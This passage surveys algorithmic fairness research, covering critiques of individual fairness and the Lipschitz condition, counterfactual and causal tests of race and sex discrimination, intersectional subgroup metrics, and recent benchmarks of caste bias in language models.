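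A model, rather than human judges, could find the features that best predict the outcome. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this uses one predictive algorithm to check the fairness of another. The second algorithm may be unfair as well, and checking it in the same way would require a third. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so give different metrics, with no obvious way to choose between them. Predicting an outcome also reintroduces the outcome label and any bias in it.

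Dwork and colleagues also mention letting people help choose the metric that an online service applies to them. Eva replies that a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias. It would be odd if this choice made a biased algorithm fair.

### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher accepts that individual fairness is useful but denies that it can define fairness or replace other tests, and gives four reasons.

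*Similar treatment is not enough.* A college that rejects everybody treats similar people alike, and so does a court that raises every defendant's risk score by the same arbitrary amount. One reply is that these decisions are wrong for some other reason, perhaps because they are unjust, but are not unfair. Fleisher finds this unconvincing because a capable applicant rejected for no reason could naturally call that unfair. A better reply is that the requirement to treat similar people alike was meant to work alongside the organisation's own aims, and few colleges want to reject everyone. But applicants then depend partly on the college's self-interest for protection.

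Similar treatment can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, show that when people want different things, the similar-treatment condition can give them outcomes they like less. Suppose two equally qualified nurses apply to a hospital, and one wants night shifts while the other wants days. The condition would allow the hospital to give both the same chance of each shift, but not to give each nurse the shift they want.

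*Human judges may share a bias.* Averaging many people's judgements reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them hold. A metric learned from these judgements could then make biased decisions look fair. Fleisher notes that researchers have had good reason to rely on human judgement, since any account of fairness has to start from it somewhere. He suggests also using group metrics, which can reveal a bias that appears only in the totals. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual consistency uniformly can restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others.

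The similarity metric depends on earlier moral judgements. Fleisher compares two universities. One uses an algorithm that prefers white applicants, which makes its predictions of student success more accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Either university could satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric. Judging that only the second is fair requires a prior view about when it is fair to take race into account.

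This is the most important objection for historical discrimination, and Fleisher also gives the best reply to it. A metric can combine people's moral judgements and apply them consistently to thousands of cases. It also makes those judgements visible, at least if the organisation publishes its metric as Dwork and colleagues recommend. If a published metric puts two applicants 0.25 apart because of advanced courses, an applicant can find that number and object to it. A vague feeling in an admissions office that students from certain schools are weaker is much harder to challenge.

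*Some values may have no common scale.* Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions, have the same grades and SAT scores, and an admissions committee can't decide between them. The committee then learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 20 points higher, but it still can't decide. Suppose the metric measures each applicant's distance from Alice, an ideal student. The committee's indecision seems to mean that Claire was as far from Alice as Bridget before the retake, and still is. But Claire's higher score must have brought her closer to Alice. No set of distances can satisfy all three statements.

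Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking might replace the metric, although it would limit differences in treatment less precisely. Group metrics avoid the problem because they don't need to measure how similar two people are. But the argument seems weaker than the other three because the condition uses distances only as upper limits. A committee that can't decide between Bridget and Claire doesn't have to record them as exactly tied. It could put them 0.05 apart and still give them equal chances. It would still have to decide how much charity work counts relative to scientific talent, but it has to do that whenever it admits one of them.

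### Manipulating a fair score

Even with an agreed metric, someone who wants to harm a group may be able to. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) starts with scores that are fair in every sense and looks for changes that harm one group but never increase the difference between any two people's scores, so the new scores must also satisfy individual fairness.

The simplest change is to subtract the same amount from everyone's score. If most of group B scores just above the cut-off for a job and most of group A scores well above it, a small subtraction excludes most of group B and leaves group A largely unaffected. One answer is to require that similar people receive similar final decisions, as Dwork and colleagues do, and not just similar scores. A strict cut-off can give two people with almost identical scores a 100 percent and a 0 percent chance of getting the job, which this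 requirement forbids if they are similar. This makes the requirement very demanding, and Fleisher cites an objection by B. Johnson and Jordan that a principle of this kind would rule out a minimum age for driving.

Räz's more elaborate method also works when the score is itself the person's chance of being chosen. It folds the scale, like a strip of paper, so that part of it runs backwards. Here is one way to fold it between 0.6 and 0.8:

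| Original chance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

No two people are further apart than before, so the condition still holds. But if most of group B was between 0.6 and 0.8, its strongest members now have worse chances than its weakest. The employer could later cite the poor performance of those it hired as a reason to avoid the group, which is the kind of abuse that individual fairness was meant to prevent. The fold also reduces the chances of everyone above 0.8, so it would only suit someone who cares more about harming group B than about choosing good candidates. Räz suggests also requiring that scores keep their order, which would prevent this kind of fold.

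Manipulation is easier for someone who controls the metric. Suppose the data identify everyone uniquely, for example by including their fingerprints, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. Two people's chances of acceptance can never differ by more than 1, so every procedure passes, including one that rejects everyone in group B. Less extreme metrics have the same weakness if they give a lot of weight to details that distinguish one person from another.

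Binns argues that individual fairness is a kind of group fairness with very small groups and doesn't really treat people as individuals, because everyone with the same features gets the same result. Räz correctly replies that with enough features, no two people are the same. But when everyone counts as unique in this way, individual fairness no longer restricts what an organisation can do to them.

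### Comparing groups instead of people

Eva concludes that it is better to apply the idea of similar treatment to groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Scores that are accurate probabilities within each group meet this requirement automatically, as in the trial of 200 workers.

Base rate tracking has the advantage that nobody has to decide how similar two people are. Eva compares it with individual fairness on six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent, and finds that it does at least as well on four, including redlining. It does worse when a company swaps the scores of strong and weak applicants in the same group, because the group's average stays the same. It can also miss a company that rejects one well-qualified member of the majority to make its treatment of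 a minority look even-handed. Eva replies that other group metrics, such as equal error rates, would detect these practices in realistic cases. They should detect a large number of swaps, but one token rejection would hardly change any group's error rate.

Base rate tracking also has a serious weakness if past discrimination has affected the base rates. In the earlier police example, the groups reoffended equally often, but base rate tracking applied to the police records would require group B's average risk score to be 8 percentage points higher. The Lipschitz condition might permit this gap but would never require it. Eva argues that a statistical test should judge the algorithm, not the process that produced its data, and that decision-makers can still make allowances for a disadvantaged group when they use the scores. He also points out that the Lipschitz condition would detect the problem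 no better if its metric relied on whatever features predicted the outcome.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, try to keep the comparison between individuals while also measuring effects on groups. They argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence, which for the Lipschitz condition is a single pair of people. They also want a measure of unfairness to have a direction, for example by ranking admission above rejection. The Lipschitz condition has no direction, so it can show that admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 are too far apart for two similar applicants, but not which applicant has a complaint.

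An auditor who knows the direction of unequal treatment can add up the harm to each group and see whether it falls mainly on one. The auditor can still name the individuals affected, who could use the evidence to challenge a decision. In Fleisher's college example, this might show that most of the applicants with complaints came from poorer families. But if the similarity metric counted advanced courses, the applicant whose school offered none would not be among them.

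## Race and sex as social positions in causal tests

Adding up the harm to each group requires a column in the data that records each person's group. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers rarely ask where this column came from. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides relied on records from Broward County that labelled defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Jeff Larson, one of ProPublica's reporters, did not know how the county had assigned the labels. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy it from other records and some rely on an officer's impression, so a person's recorded race can vary even within a single jurisdiction.

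These methods also measure different things. The race people identify with may be best for studying how they vote, while the race others see is usually more relevant to discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews 50 percent of the applicants it sees as white and 30 percent of an equal number it sees as Black. If one in ten applicants from each group identified as the other race on the application form, an auditor using the forms will find rates of 48 and 32 percent, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Past treatment can also affect the race people identify with. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had been unemployed or in prison became more likely to identify with a darker racial category.

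Their main objection is that group metrics treat racial groups as interchangeable and leave out the hierarchy between them. Swapping the two groups in the formula for demographic parity, equalised odds or calibration doesn't change the condition. If a hospital admits Black patients to a programme at a rate five percentage points lower than white patients, it fails demographic parity by as much as a hospital that does the reverse, whatever either group has experienced before.

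This symmetry can reasonably be defended, since everyone has a race and a sex, and a white man can suffer discrimination because of either. An auditor can also measure a gap with a symmetrical formula and then consider history when deciding how much the gap matters. Hanna and colleagues accept something like this. They support breaking results down by race to describe what a system does, but oppose treating equal numbers as the definition of fairness. They also reject a proposal to replace racial categories with clusters found by an algorithm, because race has real effects even though society constructed it.

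Some scholars would prefer researchers to study racism instead of race. One survey of predictive policing did this by looking at how police departments had produced their data. In nine of the 13 jurisdictions it reviewed, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The survey could identify this problem without comparing the systems' outputs by race.

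### Counterfactual fairness

Another way to go beyond statistics is to ask whether a decision would have been different if only this person's race had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made this question into a formal condition. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each fact about a person depends on other facts and on background factors, U, that nothing else in the model causes. For someone in group B with features x, the condition is

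P(D<sub>G←A</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D<sub>G←B</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = B)

The left side is this person's chance of the favourable decision if they had been in group A, and the right side is their chance as they are. The same must hold for people in group A. Checking it takes three steps:

1. Use the person's data to infer their background factors.
2. Change their group in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group, including the decision.

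In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of racial group B also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red is X = U in group A and X = U + 1 in group B, where U is aggressiveness, and a car insurer charges $100 for each point of X. A driver in group B with X = 3 pays $300. In group A, the same driver would have had X = 2 and paid $200, so the insurer fails the test even though it ignores race.

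The insurer can fix this by subtracting one point for drivers in group B, but that requires using race. Two drivers with the same taste for red now pay different prices because of their group, which is direct discrimination under Bohren and colleagues' definition. Kusner and colleagues recognise that comparing different people with the same features can reveal an effect of race even when a predictor is counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness instead compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person.

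This helps detect past discrimination. In the earlier example of unequal training, the firm met equalised odds but failed counterfactual fairness, because some able people in group B would have been trained, certified and hired if they had been in group A.

It is difficult to know what would have happened if someone's race or sex had been different. Kusner and colleagues tested their method on 21,790 American law students by predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affected students' admission test scores, college grades and first-year grades, so they could not use any of these directly. One of their models inferred a hidden quality called knowledge. Another removed the part of each score that race and sex predicted and used the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.929 with inferred knowledge and 0.918 with the remainders. The two fairer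 models therefore seemed to have 5 or 6 percent more error, but this was measured against grades that the researchers considered biased.

The first model assumed that knowledge had the same distribution in every group. This is the "we're all equal" assumption again, and the data did not establish it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally impossible to test fully, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must also choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

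Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, questions whether counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity. If a decision depends only on background factors, and these have the same distribution in both groups, the selection rates must be equal, as demographic parity requires. Rosenblatt also shows that any algorithm that meets demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. On several data sets, two simple methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

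*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. The two conditions can differ before any modification. A firm that hires the most able half of group A and a random half of group B meets demographic parity, but it may reject some of the most able people in group B, who would certainly have been hired if they had belonged to group A. Recognizing this requires an assumption about who would have been among the most able in the other group, which has to come from the causal model.

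### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

A causal test can leave out some effects of race or sex. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

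Two invented departments are enough to reproduce the overall rates:

| | Admission rate for both sexes | Men: applied, admitted | Women: applied, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 60% | 600, 360 | 375, 225 |
| Department 2 | 20% | 400, 80 | 625, 125 |
| Total | | 1,000, 440 | 1,000, 350 |

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, distinguishes the direct effect of sex on admission, through the university's response to an applicant's sex, from the indirect effect, through the applicant's choice of department. In the invented example, changing the sex on every form would change no decisions, so the direct effect is zero. If women chose departments in the same proportions as men, their admission rate would rise from 35 to 44 percent, so the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap.

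Pearl identifies the direct effect with intentional discrimination, and by that test this university has done nothing wrong. But the university fails the basic version of counterfactual fairness, because some of the women it rejected would have applied to Department 1 if they had been men. Kusner and colleagues mention versions that exempt chosen causal routes, but the model can't determine which routes to exempt. Someone who exempts the choice of department also stops asking why women avoid Department 1, or why the university offers so few places in the subjects they prefer.

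### The modularity objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagram itself. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, restate the objection as an argument about race:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that each can change without disturbing the rest of the model.
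3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise is widely accepted. American courts, for example, ask whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different.

The second comes from how causal models work. The Berkeley diagram amounts to two equations, department = f(sex) and admission = g(sex, department). Modularity means we can change f, so that women choose departments as men do, without changing g. The calculation of the indirect effect relied on modularity when it kept each department's admission rate fixed.

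The third premise, the controversial one, depends on a distinction between what causes something and what makes it the thing it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are what water consists of, not its cause.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is Catholicism. Suppose a causal diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sunday. If the diagram is modular, we should be able to imagine every Catholic attending synagogue on Saturday instead, while Catholicism keeps its meaning and its other effects. That makes no sense, because the Mass is part of what Catholicism is. One person can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics stopped, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion.

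They argue that sex is similar. In our society, part of what it means to be a man or a woman is that people expect men to do mathematics. If women applied to mathematics departments as often as men, this expectation might disappear and admissions tutors might judge applicants differently. Changing f would then also change g.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex discrimination is distinctive because of the social patterns that the diagram shows as effects of sex. They reject the view that sex is just a physical trait, separate from the expectations attached to it. As an illustration, they describe an admissions tutor who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may be wrong, but it is not like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no wider social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics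 and treated them as a type, rejecting them would become a familiar kind of discrimination.

The earlobe example explains well why the law protects some traits and not others, but it is less convincing as an objection to causal tests of single decisions. Money is socially constructed too, yet a shopkeeper can find out what happens when a customer offers a larger banknote, because one sale does not change what money means. Similarly, changing the sex on one application does not change society's expectations.

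The objection is much stronger against questions about whole populations. For example, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the question of what the effect of race would be if Black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. Being Black would probably mean something different in that world, and we may learn little from today's data about how employers there would behave.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make a social category what it is. People could then debate which ways of acting on the category are wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not construct such a diagram for sex, and they acknowledge that deciding what is wrong would still require a moral theory.

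### Changing something other than race

Several defenders of causal tests have looked for something easier to change in an experiment than race. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying perceived race, because a researcher can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race but not the race itself. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with perceived race, because people's perceptions of race are tied to their perceptions of things such as education and neighbourhood.

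Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives the example of a prosecutor whose file names the arrested person as either DeShawn or Connor. The name may change the race, neighbourhood and criminal record that the prosecutor imagines. Leavitt reports that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued in a 2025 paper that these associations are part of what it means for a name to be racial. Leavitt accepts that they may be right and treats the combined change as legitimate to measure.

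Suppose changing Connor to DeShawn raises the rate of criminal charges by 6 percentage points and changes the race that 75 percent of prosecutors perceive. The effect among those prosecutors is then 6/0.75, or 8 points. This calculation assumes that no prosecutor perceives Connor as Black and DeShawn as white, and that the name affects decisions only through what prosecutors perceive. It also assumes that if the name doesn't change a prosecutor's perception of race, it doesn't change their other perceptions either.

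Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements such as name and neighbourhood that researchers can change one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one element may alter how the others relate to each other. For example, if researchers flooded a city with job applications from people called Jamal, employers might come to associate the name with race differently. Mossé and colleagues think this effect matters for sweeping changes, such as new policies, but that researchers can ignore it in most audits because they are small.

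Naftali Weinberger regards a name as a signal of race, not part of it, so an experiment can change the name as if it were changing race. Mossé and colleagues worry that college, income and social status would also have to be signals. That would leave little of race except appearance and ancestry, which would mean rejecting the theory of race behind the third premise, a problem only for people who accept that theory.

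### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues want to treat names and education as part of race and still say that race causes worse treatment. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. An object can't change from red to blue without also changing shade, but its colour can still be a cause. We only have to avoid putting red and crimson in the same model as if they were separate causes.

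They therefore use two models. The high-level model contains race, and the low-level model contains what race consists of, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education. An alignment specifies which combinations of these details correspond to which race. It must also be causally consistent, meaning that changing the details has the same effect as the corresponding change in race. For the bird, changing crimson to cyan must have the same effect as changing scarlet to turquoise, since both are changes from red to blue.

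They apply this to a well-known résumé audit by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, and a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Consider two résumés that are identical except that one belongs to Greg and the other to Jamal. Many different people could have sent each of them. Most of those who could have sent Greg's are white, and most of those who could have sent Jamal's are Black. If the alignment is causally consistent, then

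P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it. The audit measures the right side, which reveals the left side. Changing the name is one way of changing race, so race and name no longer have to change independently. Modularity has to hold only within each model, and the argument from the third premise to the conclusion fails.

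Whether the equation is true is another matter. Suppose these are the callback rates for four otherwise identical résumés:

| | Mostly white college | Historically Black college |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 12% | 10% |
| Jamal | 8% | 6% |

Most people with Greg's first résumé are white, and most people with any of the other three are probably Black. Changing only the name, only the college, or both therefore changes the likely race. But these changes reduce callbacks by 4, 2 and 6 points respectively, so there is no single effect of race.

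Mossé and colleagues allow the alignment to be only approximately consistent, in which case the overall effect is some kind of average. The size of the differences is an empirical question, but deciding how much difference to tolerate and how much weight to give each change is partly a value judgement. Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any real alignment is consistent enough, and they cite the philosopher Alexander Tolbert, who doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for race to explain much.

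### What to hold fixed

An auditor must also decide which people to compare. A résumé from a mostly white college might be typical for people called Greg but unusual for people called Jamal. The comparison is still worth making if we think Black graduates of that college should have the same opportunities as their white classmates. But employers who treat these graduates alike may still discriminate against Black applicants from other colleges.

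Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a similar problem about arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A study might compare a Black person and a white person who were both arrested there, but prosecutors may find the Black person's presence expected and the white person's surprising. Leavitt replies that the unexpected white person is still white, because membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent. A study can therefore hold the neighbourhood fixed or let it vary, and either comparison measures a genuine effect of race.

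Leavitt calls these the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect. In the table above, suppose half of Black applicants and no white applicants attended a historically Black college. With the college held fixed, the effect of the name is 4 points. If each group instead has its usual mix of colleges, white applicants get callbacks 12 percent of the time and Black applicants 7 percent (the average of 8 and 6), a gap of 5 points.

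Leavitt proves that a credible experiment does not have to hold everything else equal, although researchers have often assumed that it must. Chance must decide which employer receives which résumé, and every combination that matters must appear in the experiment, but race can be related to the other details on the résumés. The same experiment can therefore estimate both effects. The iterated audit by Bohren and colleagues also let a relevant difference vary with race, by giving applicants with Black names less experience.

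If the résumés match the real applicants, the within-race effect is essentially the gap that demographic parity measures, except that every employer sees the same mix of people. Like that gap, this effect combines the effects of earlier discrimination with any differences that have an innocent explanation.

Whether a study estimates the all-else-equal effect or the within-race effect can change its conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning which tested whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was clearly positive.

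Isolating one trait can also change whom a study is about. A French résumé audit by Claire Adida and colleagues compared a Muslim and a Christian applicant, both of Senegalese origin, and found that employers were less likely to respond to the Muslim. This comparison isolates religion well, but public debate in France is mostly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa, and the study did not include them.

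A study can also hold some factors fixed and let others vary. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, defined racial disparities in health care to exclude differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences. Researchers who follow this definition compare equally ill patients but let income differ between racial groups. They make the moral judgement that illness justifies a difference in care but poverty does not.

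Holding everything except sex fixed can produce an odd test of sex discrimination. Mossé and colleagues imagine sending a man and a woman to job interviews with the same answers, make-up and skirt. This would be a sensible way to study how employers treat men who break dress conventions, but a poor way to find out how they treat ordinary male and female applicants.

The Supreme Court faced this choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex but hold different traits fixed, and a causal model could represent either one.

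Mossé and colleagues also distinguish between attribute discrimination and norm discrimination. Attribute discrimination depends on whether a person would have been treated better if their race or sex had been different. Norm discrimination depends on whether they would have been treated better if society had given that race or sex a different meaning. When a mathematics department rejects a woman, testing for attribute discrimination means considering what would have happened if she had been a man, while testing for norm discrimination means considering what would have happened if nobody thought of mathematics as a male subject.

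The second question covers much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted to ask, and it is still causal. It is also closer to the historical and structural discrimination that group metrics can miss. Researchers can't answer it with a résumé audit, because they can change the name on an application but not a society's beliefs about women and mathematics. They would have to compare places or periods in which those beliefs differed, and many other things would differ too.

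## Culture, caste and overlapping groups

Most fairness metrics and résumé audits test one characteristic at a time, such as race or sex, which the tester must choose in advance. They can therefore miss discrimination against a group the tester did not include. They can also miss harms other than unequal decision outcomes, such as stereotyping.

### Overlapping groups

Suppose a company selects half of its 1,040 applicants:

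| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 288 of 600 (48%) | 112 of 200 (56%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Black | 112 of 200 (56%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
| All | 400 of 800 (50%) | 120 of 240 (50%) | 520 of 1,040 (50%) |

Demographic parity holds exactly by race and by sex, yet the company selects only 8 of the 40 Black women, or 20 percent. At the overall rate of 50 percent, it would have selected 20. The company offsets this shortfall in the race and sex totals by selecting 12 extra Black men and 12 extra white women. Those groups are larger, so their rates rise by only 6 points.

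The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how forms of disadvantage combine. One of her examples was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976). General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued, but the court refused to let them combine race and sex in one claim. It rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white.

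One technical reply is to test many more groups. In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness, which applies a group metric to a large collection of overlapping groups. For demographic parity, it requires that for every group g in the collection,

P(g) × |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ

where P(g) is the group's share of all applicants and γ is a small tolerance. Multiplying by the group's size keeps chance variation in tiny groups from counting as a violation, but it also makes small groups matter less. In the table, Black women are 3.8 percent of applicants and their rate is 30 points below average, which gives 1.2 points. White men are 58 percent of applicants and only 2 points below average, which also gives 1.2. An auditor should report the raw gap too, since chance would rarely produce a 30-point gap even among 40 people.

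The number of groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 59,048 groups if each group is defined by one or more of them. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst fairness violation is computationally hard in general, although ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends calibration in a similar way. Among the members of any group in the collection who have the same score, the share with the outcome should be close to that score. Suppose a score of 0.6 is accurate for women and for Black workers overall, but 80 percent of the Black women who score 0.6 turn out to be good workers. The procedure raises their scores to 0.8, then checks every group again, because the change may have made another group's scores inaccurate. Each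 correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops. The procedure still depends on the outcome label, so if supervisors underrate Black women, it will lower their scores to match those ratings.

These methods can close the gap in the table if someone has recorded the relevant characteristics, but often nobody has. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes several reasons, including privacy law and companies' fear of liability if they discover discrimination and have no plan to fix it. Many companies instead guess people's groups with a statistical model, which is cheap but adds errors.

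Critics of the technical approach want research to explain how discrimination arises, as well as measure it in smaller subgroups. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, reports Anna Lauren Hoffmann's argument that fairness research has inherited from the law the practice of treating one characteristic at a time, and neglects how the different forms of oppression arise and interact. At General Motors, a table broken down by both race and sex would have shown that Black women lost their jobs, but not that they had the least seniority because the company had refused to hire them earlier.

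### Adding up or interacting

Researchers can answer part of this criticism with statistics. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model's treatment of a combination of identities differs from the sum of its treatment of each one. They contrast this with how auditors commonly call a combination intersectional if it fares worse than either identity alone.

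Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman differs from a Hindu man by 3 points on one scale and 4 on the other, a distance of 5 points (√(3² + 4²)). That is more than either effect alone, so the common rule flags her, even though her two identities don't interact.

Rahul and colleagues tested both methods on 150 artificial data sets with no interactions. The common rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of identities in each data set, while their method flagged an average of 0.09. When they added interactions to the data, their method found 84 percent of them, and the common rule found 32 percent even after they improved its statistical test. Their method made more false alarms when they rounded the answers as a questionnaire does, but still far fewer than the published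 alternatives.

They then asked 13 open language models to answer questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian people, and found interactions in only 3 percent of pairs on average. The strongest were between gender identity and sexual orientation. When they changed the identities of otherwise identical people, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

Rahul and colleagues say that their measure detects interaction between biases, not harm. A Muslim woman is still subject to both biases when they don't interact, and she may be worse off than someone with a small interaction. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because a developer can work on each bias separately if they add, whereas removing each bias on average may leave the bias against the combination unchanged if they interact.

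Crenshaw's own claim was broader. She wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and the General Motors case depended on the company's history and the court's rules. Someone still has to find such a history, though a regression can show where to look.

### Categories that do not travel

An audit can check every combination of the groups it lists and still list the wrong groups. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues argued that standard fairness methods rest on Western assumptions. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised communities in India, and analysed how Indian organisations were using algorithms.

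Sambasivan and colleagues found that the data often misrepresented people. About half of India's population was offline, and many women shared a phone with relatives, so one account could record several people's behaviour. Models therefore fitted middle-class men best. Developers also applied lower standards of protection to Indian users, and institutions trusted AI too readily. Adding a caste column to the data would address none of these problems. The researchers called for better data, work with the affected communities, and ways to challenge decisions.

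Caste is a hereditary ranking that families have maintained largely by marrying within their own group. The traditional order runs from Brahmins through Kshatriyas and Vaishyas to Shudras, with Dalits outside and below it. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticizes fairness research for measuring racism, sexism and other forms of oppression in the same way. Even assigning people to caste groups can be difficult. An auditor who has no caste records may try to infer caste from names, but *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that the accuracy of this method varies. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 75.3 percent of names in land records from Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, but only 57.7 percent of the names of village heads in Rajasthan. The same audit would therefore miss more discrimination in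 Rajasthan.

### Tests for caste bias

Recent tests of language models avoid that problem by stating or implying a fictional person's caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a short story about two people and asks, for example, which of them is a criminal. The story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it is unknown. The story implies each person's caste only through a cue, such as a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The bias score is 0 if a model always declines to guess or guesses evenly, and 1 if it always chooses the stereotyped answer.

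Eight open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, the highest of six characteristics, compared with 0.43 for socioeconomic status and 0.11 for religion. Giving the models fairness instructions and five worked examples nearly eliminated most of the biases, but caste bias was still 0.23. On a much smaller set of questions, the closed models Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.23 and 0.15 for caste without the instructions or examples. The test's caste cues are also less well validated than its other cues, because only ten people in India checked them.

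The ranking of biases depends on the test. *IndiCASA* (2025) found similar scores for caste and socioeconomic status, and often higher ones for disability. Scores can also vary with the language of the test, even within India. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five older language models on stereotypes from Goa, using a scale on which 50 percent means no preference for the stereotype. For caste, the scores ranged from 53.5 to 67.3 percent in English, but three models scored between 43.6 and 51.5 percent in Konkani, the local language. One possible reason is that Konkani has its own caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which the models may not have learned well, so a low score could reflect poor knowledge of Konkani rather than fairness.

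Other tests examine advice. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, what an Indian technology worker should earn or charge. When two requests differed only in one detail of the person's identity, the figures differed by 20.2 percent on average, roughly the gap between 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees. That average combines caste with religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location. It also ignores the direction of each difference, so it would count erratic answers as well as consistent bias. The benchmark uses a separate statistic to check whether the same groups consistently receive higher figures.

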